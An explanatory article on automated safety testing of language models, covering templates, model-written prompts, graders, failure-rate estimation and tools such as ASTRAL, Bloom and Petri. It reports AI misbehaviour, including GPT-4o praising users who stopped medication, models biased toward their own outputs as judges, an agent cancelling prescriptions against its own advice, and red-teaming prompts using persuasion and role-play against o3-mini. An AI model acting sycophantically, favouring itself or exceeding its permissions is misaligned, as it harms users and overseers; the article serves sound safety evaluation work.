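# Automated prompt generation and web scraping in AI safety testing

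## What automated safety testing does and why teams use it

Automated safety testing uses software to check how a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, behaves in situations where a bad answer could hurt someone. Developers do most of it before they release a model. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) calls the message a user submits to a chatbot the prompt and the message the model returns the response. A safety test repeats this exchange many times under controlled conditions. Testers send a collection of prompts (the test set) to the model they want to examine (the target model). A grader, which may be a person, a simple program or another language model, decides whether each response shows the behaviour the testers are looking for. A response that shows it is a failure, and the test's result is the failure rate, the share of responses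 that are failures. This rate depends on the prompts, so a different test set would give a different rate for the same model.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their blood pressure tablets make them dizzy and that they want to stop taking them. Testers want to know how often the chatbot advises such people to stop a prescribed medicine without seeing a doctor. Something similar happened in April 2025, after OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. One user posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to say it was proud of them for coming off their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes similar praise for a user who had stopped several medicines and reported hearing radio signals through the walls. These are users' reports, so they don't show how common such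 replies were, but many people are exposed. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about healthcare and that over 40 million people ask about it every day. In the United States, seven in ten of these conversations take place outside clinic hours, when a doctor is hard to reach.

Before counting failures, the team has to write a rule that tells graders what counts as one. A reply that congratulates a user who has already quit a medication should probably count, even though it contains no advice. A reply that tells someone with a swelling throat to stop taking a new drug and call an ambulance should not, because that is the right advice. Many responses fall in between, such as a list of reasons to quit that ends with a line about doctors. Testers often grade these on a scale. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across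 Urgency Levels* used five grades to rate how clearly responses warned the patient or sent them to a doctor, and covered 908 responses from four models to 227 real patient questions. To calculate a failure rate from such a scale, someone must choose the grade at which failure begins, and the rate depends on that choice.

### The steps of an automated test

After settling the rule, the team obtains prompts, filters them, runs them on the target model, grades the responses, and estimates a rate.

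Prompts can come from people, scripts, language models or the web. For the medicine test, a pharmacist might write forty messages by hand. A script could put the names of two hundred drugs into each of them, and a language model could write a thousand new ones from a short description. A script or model that writes prompts is called a generator. Writing prompts is the step where automation saves the most labour. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used its tool Bloom to build test sets for four kinds of misbehaviour and needed only a few days to conceive, refine and generate them.

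Generators also produce many useless prompts, so testers then filter them. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) includes a rubric with three grades. A prompt is poor, and needs rewriting, if no real user would plausibly send it, if it is too broad or too easy to pose any risk, or if nobody can tell what it is meant to test. A high-quality prompt has a clear target and enough detail to make compliance easy to judge, and it either resembles a realistic message or puts real pressure on the model. As a side effect, discarding prompts that are too easy leaves a set that is harder than what users send.

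A script sends the prompts to the model in parallel and stores the responses. A model's output varies between runs, so Anthropic recommends several attempts at each task and calls each attempt a trial. This variation matters for safety because the same prompt can draw a harmless response in one trial and a harmful one in another. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) treats the number of attempts as a choice between breadth and depth. A team that can collect 10,000 responses may try 10,000 prompts once each or 1,000 prompts ten times each. The first plan covers more situations, and the second can reveal a prompt that draws a harmful response one time in ten.

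Grading used to limit how much safety testing teams could do. For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), sixteen physicians judged four chatbots' answers to 222 questions, and few teams could repeat that every week. A language model can grade thousands of responses overnight, but its grades need checking. Anthropic's researchers scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of eleven candidate grader models. The rank correlation with the human scores ranged from 0.23 for the worst grader to 0.86 for the best.

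A weak grader can change a test's result. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether two models would still refuse benchmark prompts after the prompts were altered. The models had refused nearly all of the originals. Researchers ran 1,836 altered prompts on both models. Automated classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a refusal seemed to have turned into compliance, and human reviewers confirmed 19. Classifier errors don't explain the whole gap, because the reviewers also rejected cases where the alteration had changed the request. Still, a team that trusted the automated count would have reported about sixteen times as many failures as the reviewers confirmed.

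The last step, estimation, can be as simple as dividing 30 failures by 1,000 responses to get 3%. Software does the arithmetic, but people have to work out what the 3% is a percentage of. They also have to decide what to test. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, puts defining objectives before running tests. The agency considers automated benchmarks particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but says they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

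### Why teams want scale

Red teaming, the older way to look for failures, means deliberately trying to make a model fail. People did this by hand, and many still do. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, treats red teaming as separate from ordinary evaluation and notes that some of it can run automatically. *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) describes the problems with doing it all by hand. Experts only probe the dangers they know about. Testers get tired and return to the same ideas. They also spend their days reading toxic material, a burden that falls heavily on people from marginalised groups, whose experience the work most needs.

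Hand-written tests also become less useful over time. Anthropic gives two reasons: the prompts can end up in the training data of later models, and models can improve so much that a test no longer measures what its makers cared about. A medical study, *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions*, recommends repeating tests after every change to the model, its retrieval system or its interface. A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks would struggle to convene a panel of physicians each time.

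Test sets are also small compared with the volume of real use. Chatterji and colleagues counted about 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day in June 2025, or roughly 30,000 a second. Usage has grown since then, and CTV News reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had passed a billion active users. If 5% of the June 2025 messages concerned healthcare, people sent about 130 million healthcare messages a day. A large test set of 10,000 prompts equals about a third of a second of ChatGPT's total traffic at the June 2025 rate. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* also compares thousands of test examples with billions of daily queries, and warns that tests of ordinary size can easily miss a rare behaviour.

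People wrote the first large sets of test prompts, including one of 38,961 prompts from human red teaming that Radharapu and colleagues used as a comparison. Templates, which are sentences with blanks that a script fills from lists, then let one writer turn a sentence into hundreds. In 2022, Perez and colleagues had language models write the prompts. A year later, Radharapu and colleagues combined templates with model-written prompts. Their model listed dangerous activities, text formats and regions, then wrote prompts from combinations of them.

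### The test distribution and the deployment distribution

Adding more prompts to a test does not make it more like real use. The test distribution is the mix of prompts that a testing method produces, and the deployment distribution is the mix that the model receives from real users. In the medicine example, the two differ greatly. Testers who want to see failures will write many messages as users who are set on quitting their medicine and want encouragement, while real users mostly ask about side effects, missed doses and whether they can have a glass of wine.

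Some invented numbers show what the difference does. Suppose there are only two kinds of message about medicines, and two models to choose from.

| Kind of message | Share of test set | Share of real use | Failure rate, model A | Failure rate, model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary question about a medicine | 50% | 99% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| User set on quitting who wants support | 50% | 1% | 10% | 5% |

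The overall failure rate is the average of the failure rates for each kind of message, weighted by that kind's share of the total. On the test set, model A fails 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.05% of the time, and model B fails 2.65% of the time. In real use, A's rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 0.2%, and B's is about 0.35%. The test therefore overstates A's rate by a factor of about 25. It also ranks the models in the wrong order, because B fails about half as often as A in the test but about 1.7 times as often in real use. Adding another million prompts in the same proportions would not correct either error.

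Radharapu and colleagues warn that a developer who borrows a public test set could also underestimate a new product's risks. They searched four such sets for the dangerous activities, text formats and regions that mattered to a hypothetical writing product, and found very few mentions of them.

### Finding failures, comparing models, estimating rates

How much the mismatch matters depends on what the team wants from the test. It matters very little if the team wants to find a new kind of failure, because one convincing example is enough to start an investigation, and it makes sense to test situations that users seldom encounter. Anthropic's tool Petri works this way. It holds varied conversations with the target model, scores them for many behaviours at once, and flags the worrying ones for people to read. The flagged conversations are leads to investigate, and the share that turn out to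 be real failures doesn't measure how often users will encounter one.

Automated tests failed to catch a problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that these tests had generally looked good and that a small trial with real users had gone well. Its safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, and none of its pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy, the habit of pleasing the user at the expense of good advice. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. More tests of the same kind would probably not have helped, since none of the graders checked for sycophancy.

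To compare models, testers should give every model the same prompts and use the same grader, so that a difference in the rates reflects a difference between the models. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on continual learning in language models, describes a set of 11,167 cases that was fixed before testing began, with 3,867 base prompts and 7,300 variants designed to put the models under pressure. The testers captured all the responses before grading them in a separate step. They had not checked the automated grades against human judgement. Grading errors matter less in a comparison if the grader is equally wrong about every model, but that may not have been true here, because the grader, GLM-5.2, was also one of the models under test.

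A comparison made on test prompts may not carry over to real use. Anthropic found that changing Bloom's settings, such as the length of the conversations, shifted the failure rates but left the ranking of models largely the same. That doesn't show whether users would see the same ranking. In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues examined a set of difficult prompts that had drawn bad behaviour from earlier models. They looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some type of forbidden content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change in seven of them, which is about what chance would produce, though 13 cases is a small sample.

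Estimating how often a failure will occur in use is the most demanding purpose of testing, because the test prompts must match the proportions in which users send them. Williams and colleagues approximate this by sampling recent conversations at random, and they report failures per 100,000 model responses. Such a sample is poor at finding rare failures. Of 100,000 ChatGPT messages chosen at random, about 5,000 would concern health, and only some of those would come from people thinking of stopping a medicine. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) therefore keeps targeted tests for severe but rare dangers. A team can write a thousand messages from users determined to stop a medicine in an afternoon and learn a good deal about how the model handles them, but it still won't know how many such users there are.

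## Writing test questions with templates and language models

The quickest way to produce thousands of messages about stopping a medicine is to write a few dozen phrases and let a script combine them. The script works from a template such as "I'm [speaker]. I take [medicine] and I want to stop because [reason]." Suppose the team lists 12 medicines, 10 reasons for stopping (dizziness, cost, feeling better, something a friend said) and 8 kinds of speaker (a student, a lorry driver, a retired nurse). It also writes the sentence in 5 phrasings, which run from a request for advice to an announcement that the speaker has already stopped. The script writes one prompt for every combination:

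12 × 10 × 8 × 5 = 4,800 prompts

The team has written only 35 entries (12 + 10 + 8 + 5), so a pharmacist can check them all quickly. Adding a thirteenth medicine creates another 400 prompts. The same lists always produce the same prompts, so another team can rebuild the test exactly.

### What templates are good for

Each medicine appears in 400 of the 4,800 prompts, each reason in 480, each kind of speaker in 600 and each phrasing in 960. Someone writing freely would probably cover the medicines less evenly, with dozens of messages about antidepressants and none about blood thinners.

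Templates also let testers change one factor at a time. For example, the reasons "it costs too much" and "I feel better now" might each appear in 480 prompts, matched in pairs that differ only in the reason. If the target model fails on 24 of the cost prompts (5%) and 72 of the others (15%), the medicines, speakers and phrasings can't explain the gap, because they are identical in the two groups. The model might fail on both prompts in 20 pairs, only on "I feel better now" in 52, and only on cost in 4. Some pairs will differ just because a model's output varies between runs, but chance alone would seldom give a split of 52 to 4.

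Medical researchers use this design to look for bias. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment in which Omar and colleagues presented 1,000 emergency department cases in 32 versions each, changing the patient's social characteristics but not the clinical facts. Nine models produced more than 1.7 million outputs. The models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ subgroups six to seven times as often as for other patients, and advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. Since only the social characteristics changed, they must have caused these differences. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality of Large Language Model–Generated Nursing Care* gave 96 patient profiles to GPT-4 and collected 9,600 care plans, an average of 100 per profile. Repeating each profile helps to separate differences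 between patients from ordinary variation between runs.

Templates are most popular in bias testing. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 public safety datasets released up to December 2024 and found that 26 came from templates, including 16 of the 33 datasets about bias. One of them, HolisticBias, combines 26 sentence templates with about 600 descriptions of people to produce 459,800 test cases. Since 26 × 600 is only 15,600, most of the total must come from sentences with more than one blank, where the lengths of the lists multiply.

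### Where templates fall short

MLCommons, an organisation that publishes AI benchmarks, used templates to build the safety test described in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024). Experts wrote 725 sentence fragments, each describing a hazard, and two other experts checked every fragment. A script put the fragments into 32 templates to produce 43,090 prompts. The templates cover 13 types of interaction, such as asking how to do something, asking whether to do it, announcing an intention, and seeking approval. The medicine test would also benefit from this variety, because a model that answers "should I stop?" carefully may still congratulate someone who says "I've stopped".

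The benchmark's designers considered having a language model write the prompts, but wrote them by hand instead to get consistent coverage. The set is still lopsided, with 27,250 prompts (63% of the total) in the hate category and 1,810 in the suicide and self-harm category. The script also filled in the names of protected groups, which multiplied the hate prompts. Templates therefore produce a balanced set only if someone checks how many prompts they generate in each category. A single failure rate over all 43,090 prompts would mostly measure how a model handles hate speech. MLCommons avoided that by grading each category separately and using a model's worst category grade as its overall grade.

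The designers call their method "highly scalable" but say it "lacks diversity". Their prompts are short and grammatical, with no spelling mistakes or emoji. The designers also left out prompts whose danger depends heavily on context. A medicine test can't easily do the same, because the danger of a message about stopping tablets depends on whether the user's doctor has agreed to it or doesn't know. Röttger and colleagues doubt that either templates or language models can reproduce the messiness of what people type.

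A script that combines lists without checks will produce some implausible prompts, such as one about an 80-year-old who wants to stop taking the contraceptive pill. It may also pair a medicine with a reason for stopping that changes the right answer, such as a swelling throat, which makes stopping the drug good advice. The team has to delete such combinations or write separate rules for them. Because many of the 4,800 prompts resemble each other, they give less information than 4,800 unrelated messages would.

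### Having a language model write the questions

A language model can write more varied questions than a template built on a fixed sentence. For *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues used language models to generate 154 datasets. Many of the questions offered two answers, one of them labelled as showing the behaviour under test. Crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, rated the questions as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. On some datasets they agreed with the labels more often than they did with those on comparable questions written by people.

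A team using this method first describes the behaviour it wants to test. For the medicine test, the team might write that a chatbot should never encourage someone to stop a prescribed medicine without talking to a clinician, and then ask for messages that would reveal whether it does. Small differences in this description can affect which failures the prompts reveal. *AILuminate* (2025), MLCommons's successor to its template benchmark, accepts medical advice that comes with a disclaimer and tells graders not to judge whether the advice is accurate. Prompts written to that description would test for missing disclaimers and might never reveal a chatbot that recommends stopping insulin and then adds "but ask your doctor".

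Next, the team writes sample questions, perhaps ten, and shows the generator a few of them at a time. The description, the examples and the generator's settings together make up the seed. Drawing different examples for each request helps stop the generator from repeatedly producing variations on the same example. Some teams also add a random instruction to each request, such as to set the question in a particular profession or give it a long, complicated background.

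The team then samples from the generator, which means asking it for questions repeatedly. A language model builds text by choosing each next word, or piece of a word, at random from a list weighted by probability. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how often it chooses less likely words. The software raises each candidate's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If one word is nine times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is only 9^(1/1.4), or about 4.8, times as likely at a temperature of 1.4. Higher temperatures therefore produce more unusual questions, but also more nonsensical ones.

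Generators repeat themselves, so the next step is to remove duplicates. Deleting exact copies is easy. To find near-copies, software converts each question into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that questions with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then drops one question from any pair whose embeddings are closer than a set threshold. If the threshold is too large, the software may treat "can I stop my statin?" and "can I stop my insulin?" as the same question, although a wrong answer to the second could kill someone within days. Asking for 40 questions in one request also reduces repeats, because the generator's earlier questions are in its context while it writes the later ones.

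The team then filters the questions for quality, usually by having another language model score each one against a rubric and discarding those with low scores. A cleverer check is to ask a model for the worst answer it can give, and then the best. If the two answers are the same, the question is probably confusing or triggers a refusal regardless of the model's tendencies, so it can't measure much.

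Some filters use the grades instead. For *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), researchers used a company's commercial tool to write 250 prompts and grade 5,000 responses. They then removed the 24 prompts (9.6%) that the tool had graded inconsistently, along with their 480 responses. This makes the remaining grades more trustworthy. But prompts that are hard to grade are often borderline cases, so removing them probably leaves a set that is more clear-cut than what users send.

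Finally, people read a sample of the prompts. For AILuminate, fifteen volunteers each checked the realism of 30 to 50 prompts in four languages. That is at most 750 readings for a benchmark with 24,000 prompts in English alone. Even a small sample can help estimate how many prompts are bad. If a pharmacist reads 200 of 4,000 generated messages and finds 20 bad ones, the share of bad messages in the whole set is probably between 7% and 15%. But the pharmacist can't easily tell from those 200 messages what is missing from the other 3,800.

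### A second look at the 2022 questions

Anthropic published some of the 2022 questions alongside human-written ones on the same subjects, which let later researchers compare the two. This part of the collection has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as whether an AI system wants power or wants to avoid being shut down. People wrote about a third of them and language models wrote the rest.

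In 2024, researchers ran both kinds of question on two models then in wide use. If the questions in a category measured the same tendency, a model should have scored about the same on both kinds. In the most extreme case, Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, appeared power-seeking on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. Across the categories, the average gap was 23 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku and 14 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and the differences were statistically significant in 14 of the 16 categories.

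The researchers found many errors. Some model-written questions had hints in the answer choices, including one whose options were labelled "pick this" and "don't pick this". Others contained stray formatting tags. Some records had answers but no question, some had several questions, and a few questions appeared more than ten times. In the power-seeking and wealth-seeking categories, the entire answer key was reversed.

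That last error makes the 88% hard to interpret. On a question with two options, an inverted key turns a score of 12% into 88%, and the researchers don't say whether they corrected the key before calculating the figure. Some human-written questions also offered as many as eight answers, while the model-written ones always offered two, so a model choosing at random would not necessarily get the same score on both. The 63-point gap doesn't show that either figure measures Claude 3 Haiku's inclination to seek power.

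A language model acting as judge scored the model-written questions higher than the human-written ones, despite the errors already described. On a scale of 1 to 10, the model-written questions averaged 8.1, the examples that Anthropic's researchers had written for the generator averaged 7.5, and the human-written questions averaged 7.2. Language models tend to favour their own writing, so the 2024 team chose a judge from a different developer. The team also read a sample of the scores and found them reasonable. Still, the rubric gave extra marks for sophisticated answers and for realistic situations that reveal a preference indirectly, and another rubric might have ranked the three groups differently.

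The researchers then generated new questions with a much better model, using the original definitions and examples. The gap between answers to human-written and model-written questions shrank to 2 or 3 percentage points, but only after the team had extracted the main topics of the human-written questions and told the new model to write about them. The original generator was an early internal version of Claude, and its weakness probably explains part of the problem. The team did not use the topic instructions for its final dataset, because the human-written questions had not covered every topic of interest either.

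Neither set can serve as the gold standard for the other, because the human-written questions have narrow topics and some mistakes, and the model-written ones have different topics and stranger mistakes. Making the two agree shows that a new generator can imitate the human writers, but those writers may have missed most of what matters about power-seeking. Both sets are also multiple choice, and most of the questions are about the model's own preferences. Finding out which set is more accurate would require comparing the model's answers with what it does when it has a real opportunity to gain power. The crowdworkers' high ratings in 2022 don't settle this, since a person who rates questions one at a time can approve every one without noticing that the set covers only a few topics.

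### How much newer generators have improved

The 2022 questions came from a model that is now outdated for this work. Early judgements of quality also depended on the task. For *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023), crowdworkers checked an early set of scenarios about bargaining and punishment. They rejected 80% to 83% of the model-written scenarios, but also 64% to 67% of the human-written ones, which suggests that the scenarios were hard to write or that the crowdworkers were too strict. The researchers doubted the crowdworkers' judgements and later trained a model to do the checking.

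Later results look better. For *SafeLawBench* (2025), a test of models' knowledge of law and safety, people reviewed 200 randomly chosen questions from each of the models that wrote them and judged 89.8% of the questions reasonable and useful. The tasks and standards differ too much from those of 2023 for the numbers to measure progress, though much of the improvement seems likely to be real. A defect rate of about one in ten is still high for a safety test. If a good model fails on 1% of prompts, the broken questions could easily account for more apparent failures than the model's real mistakes do.

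*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) compared newer model-written questions with questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. The SAT questions are a demanding comparison because professionals vet them, though the study did not test safety. Two language models scored about 1,000 questions from each source on 24 criteria, with 5 as the top score.

| Source of the questions | Mean score, Gemini judge | Mean score, OpenAI judge |
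| --- | --- | --- |
| SAT | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Written by Gemini | 4.89 | 4.68 |
| Written by GPT | 4.82 | 4.66 |

Both judges scored the model-written questions higher, though by less than a tenth of a point. The researchers suspect the judges may have rewarded phrasing and formatting they favor. If so, the bias is broader than each model favoring its own questions, because the OpenAI judge also gave Gemini's questions the highest score. The result is good evidence that newer generators write clean, well-formed questions, but weaker evidence that those questions are better than the SAT's. It doesn't show whether real users would ask them.

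Many teams also still rely on older material. Röttger and colleagues found that language models, most often a version of GPT-3.5, had written all the questions in 21 of the 102 safety datasets released from 2023 onwards. AILuminate's three prompt suppliers had to record whether a language model had generated or translated any part of each prompt. With that record, testers can check whether prompts made with and without a language model give different failure rates, as the 2024 researchers did.

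### Choosing the topics as well as the words

Much of the difference between the two halves of the 2022 questions was in their topics, and better writing doesn't solve that problem. Without guidance, a generator keeps returning to the topics it produces most readily, so a person has to decide what it should cover. AART, a method that Radharapu and colleagues published in 2023, makes this decision an explicit step. Before the generator writes any prompts, developers edit the model's lists of risks, text formats and regions and decide how many prompts each entry should get. The generator also explains how each prompt fits its entries, so every prompt comes with labels the team can count.

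Radharapu and colleagues skipped the editing in their demonstration, and the results show why it matters. Mexico, Europe, Africa, Asia and Micronesia accounted for 53.4% of all mentions of regions. The model had listed continents alongside countries, and nobody had separated them. Five kinds of dangerous activity, including cockfighting, made up 31.6% of the mentions of such activities. The researchers counted keywords, which is a crude measure, but few product teams would choose to give Micronesia and cockfighting such prominence.

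Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRAL*, went further and combined the arithmetic of templates with a language model's writing. Their tool has lists of 14 risk categories, 6 writing styles and 5 techniques of persuasion. The styles include slang, misspellings and role-play, and the techniques include citing an expert. For every combination the generator, GPT-3.5, writes three prompts:

14 × 6 × 5 × 3 = 1,260 prompts

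Each risk category gets 90 prompts, so the set is balanced. The model writes a new sentence for each prompt instead of filling in a blank. A medicine test could work the same way, using lists of the 12 medicines and 10 reasons. The generator would create a fictional person for each combination.

ASTRAL's generator also uses retrieval, in which software looks up relevant stored text and adds it to the generator's instructions. The stored text is a set of 20 prompts for each risk category, all of which had already drawn unsafe responses from GPT-3.5. The researchers add three examples of each style and technique. In the fullest version, the generator can also search the live web for recent news. Ugarte and colleagues added web search because public test sets go out of date. They write that fentanyl is the leading cause of drug deaths worldwide but appeared in only one of 839 entries about drugs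 in one large safety dataset.

The researchers tested seven models and found that ASTRAL uncovered nearly twice as many failures as the same number of prompts drawn at random from BeaverTails, an existing dataset. The comparison somewhat favors ASTRAL, which imitated stored examples that the researchers had chosen from BeaverTails because they worked. Imitating successful prompts makes sense for finding failures, but not for estimating how often users will see them.

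Web search barely changed the total number of failures across the seven models, which was 1,126 with it and 1,121 without. But Llama 2, which came out 16 months before the experiments, went from 21 failures to 54, while the other six models had 28 fewer between them. Ugarte and colleagues suggest that older models do worse on recent events because their developers had not trained them on such material. This is plausible, but it remains a guess because each prompt was run only once and these counts were not checked by hand.

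### Testing o3-mini before release

In January 2025, OpenAI gave the same group access to o3-mini before releasing it. The group ran 10,080 ASTRAL prompts on the model (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025, *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*). GPT-3.5 graded the responses as safe, unsafe or unknown, and the researchers read every response it graded unsafe or unknown.

| Prompts | Live web search | Number run | Stopped by a filter | Graded unsafe | Graded unknown | Failures confirmed by hand |
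| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024, risk examples only | No | 1,260 | 707 | 19 | 2 | 8 |
| November 2024, with style and persuasion examples | No | 1,260 | 762 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| November 2024, with those examples and search | Yes | 1,260 | 565 | 20 | 4 | 15 |
| January 2025, with those examples and search | Yes | 6,300 | 2,457 | 73 | 22 | 55 |
| Total | | 10,080 | 4,491 | 122 | 29 | 87 |

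The generator had access to live search for 7,560 of the prompts but not for the other 2,520. The grader flagged 122 responses as unsafe and marked 29 more as uncertain. After reading these 151, the researchers confirmed 87 failures.

Dividing 87 by 10,080 gives a failure rate of about 0.9%, but many of the prompts apparently never reached the model. OpenAI's system rejected 4,491 of them as violations of its usage policy, and the researchers counted those as safe. Without the rejected prompts, the rate is 87 out of 5,589, or 1.6%. The lower rate describes the whole system, including the filter, while the higher one is closer to describing o3-mini itself. Either could be too low, because nobody read the 5,438 responses that the grader had passed as safe.

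Search seems to have affected which failures the test found more than how many it found. In November's prompts, the version with search produced 15 confirmed failures, compared with 8 and 9 for the two versions without it. But the filter stopped fewer of the prompts written with search, so more of them reached the model. Among prompts that reached the model, the failure rates were 2.2% with search and 1.4% and 1.8% without it. With so few failures, the difference could be due to chance.

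The effect of the news is much clearer in the January prompts. Of the 55 failures, 29 were in the politics and controversial topics category, where many prompts were about President Trump's pardons for people convicted over the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The failure rate was 6.4% for the 450 prompts in that category and 0.4% for the 5,850 prompts in the other 13. A test run a month earlier could not have included the pardons, and one run a year later might have covered a different controversy, so the overall failure rate depends partly on what was in the news.

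The result of a manual review also depends on the reviewers. In one case, o3-mini gave arguments in favour of civilians using firearms. Arrieta and colleagues work in Spain, where the law heavily restricts gun ownership, and they acknowledge that reviewers from other cultures might judge such a reply differently. Three of them discussed the borderline cases until they agreed. A failure confirmed by hand is therefore more reliable than an automated flag, but on political questions other careful readers might still disagree with the judgement.

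Arrieta and colleagues concluded that o3-mini seemed safer than OpenAI's earlier models. The same 3,780 November prompts had produced 215 flagged failures from GPT-4o and 49 from o3-mini. But a filter stopped 2,034 of those prompts in the o3-mini test, and the researchers had not encountered such a filter when they tested the earlier models. They didn't know whether OpenAI would keep the filter for the public release, and they advised the company to rerun the stopped prompts if it didn't.

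## Generating whole conversations and searching for failures

Each prompt in the o3-mini test was a single message, and the grader judged a single reply. Some failures appear only after several messages. For example, a user might ask whether to stop taking a blood pressure tablet and get a sensible answer, then write that their doctor never listens, then that the tablets are ruining their life. By the fourth message the chatbot may be agreeing with them, but a test that ends after the first reply would record a pass.

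Testers can't simply write the later messages in advance, because what a user says next depends on what the model has just said. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where a user challenges a correct answer and the model apologises for a mistake it never made. A set of fixed test conversations from February 2024 caught this failure in the models of the time, but models released within a year passed almost all of them. The newer models still had the weakness. When the researchers trained a generator on those models' replies, 45%, 19% and 77% of the prompts it wrote for three tasks produced the failure, after a few thousand queries.

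Models that can use tools can fail in another way. A tool is a function that a model can call, such as one that searches files or sends an email. A model that uses tools to complete a task is called an agent. Suppose a pharmacy lets its chatbot cancel repeat prescriptions. The chatbot could correctly tell a patient to see a doctor first, but cancel the prescription anyway. A test can catch this only if it includes a prescription system or a convincing imitation of one.

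### Bloom's four stages

Anthropic's tool Bloom generates whole conversations of this kind in four stages, all of which work from the same seed (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025).

In the first stage, called understanding, a language model reads the description and examples in the seed and writes a fuller account of the behaviour, including how it comes about and why it matters. The later stages reuse this account, which keeps them on topic and makes the models less likely to refuse the work.

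In the next stage, ideation, the model invents scenarios. Each scenario specifies the situation, the user, the tools and the system prompt, which is the set of instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. For the medicine test, one scenario might involve a retired teacher who recently started taking a statin, has read an alarming article and is messaging a pharmacy's AI assistant late at night. A diversity setting controls how many scenarios are variations on one another.

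In the rollout stage, a model plays the teacher and writes each message after reading the target model's last reply. If the scenario includes tools, the teacher model also makes up their results. The conversation ends when it reaches a maximum length or when the failure occurs.

In the last stage, judgment, a grader model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly it shows the behaviour, and another model writes a report on the whole set. Bloom's main result is a failure rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. For their published results, Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, with three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of model and behaviour. That makes 19,200 conversations, far more than a team could write by hand.

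Because the rollout model improvises, the same seed produces a different conversation each time. When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, scores were steady for scenarios that usually or hardly ever produced the behaviour, but varied for those in between. This makes Bloom a poor choice for tests that change one word and hold everything else constant, for which templates work well. Longer conversations don't always produce more failures. When the researchers tested whether models favour themselves while acting as a neutral judge, the failure rate tended to drop once conversations ran beyond one turn, because the model had a chance to take back its first answer.

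### Checking Bloom against planted traits

Nobody knows how often a given model is really sycophantic, so Gupta and colleagues could not check Bloom's rate against a true one. Instead, they tested Bloom on models with known faults. Each of ten altered versions of Claude had a system prompt with instructions to show an odd trait, such as treating inanimate objects as if they had moral worth. Bloom generated 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with the ordinary version, and the researchers repeated this three times. The models that ran and graded the conversations could not see the altered system prompt. For nine of the ten traits, the altered model scored clearly higher than the ordinary one.

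The tenth trait was self-promotion. The researchers read the conversations and found that ordinary Claude promoted itself about as much as the altered version, so Bloom had no gap to detect. If they read the conversations correctly, this result hardly counts against Bloom. It does mean that the method can only check traits that the ordinary model mostly lacks.

I would be more cautious about the nine successes.

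The altered models received the same description of the trait that Bloom did, so each fault matched what Bloom was testing for. A fault that developers haven't noticed would rarely match anyone's description so well. The planted traits also appeared often, whereas a failure that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 has a 95% chance of not appearing in 50 conversations.

The results also depend on the grader. The best one, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 conversations. The true correlation probably lies between about 0.73 and 0.93, so the sample is large enough to rule out a bad grader but too small to show precisely how good this one is. With only three or four conversations for each of the 12 behaviours, the sample also provides little evidence of how well the grader handles any particular behaviour.

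A grader can also be too strict and still have a high rank correlation with human scores. If it added two points to every human score below 9, it would rank the conversations in almost the same order as people did, but every 5 and 6 would become a failure. Gupta and colleagues partly checked for this by sorting the scores into low, medium and high. The grader and the human scorers agreed most on the low and high scores, and their few large disagreements showed no pattern.

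Occasional errors are harder to rule out. A grader that wrongly fails 2% of harmless conversations has about a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 40 of them. If the target model's real failure rate were 1%, that grader would report about two false failures for every real one.

### Exploring with Petri

Bloom users have to say what to look for, but Anthropic's other tool, *Petri* (2025), can find behaviours that nobody asked about. Petri came with 111 short instructions, each describing a scenario much as a researcher might brief a colleague. In one, the tester plays a hospital patient who believes that their doctor is poisoning them through a drip.

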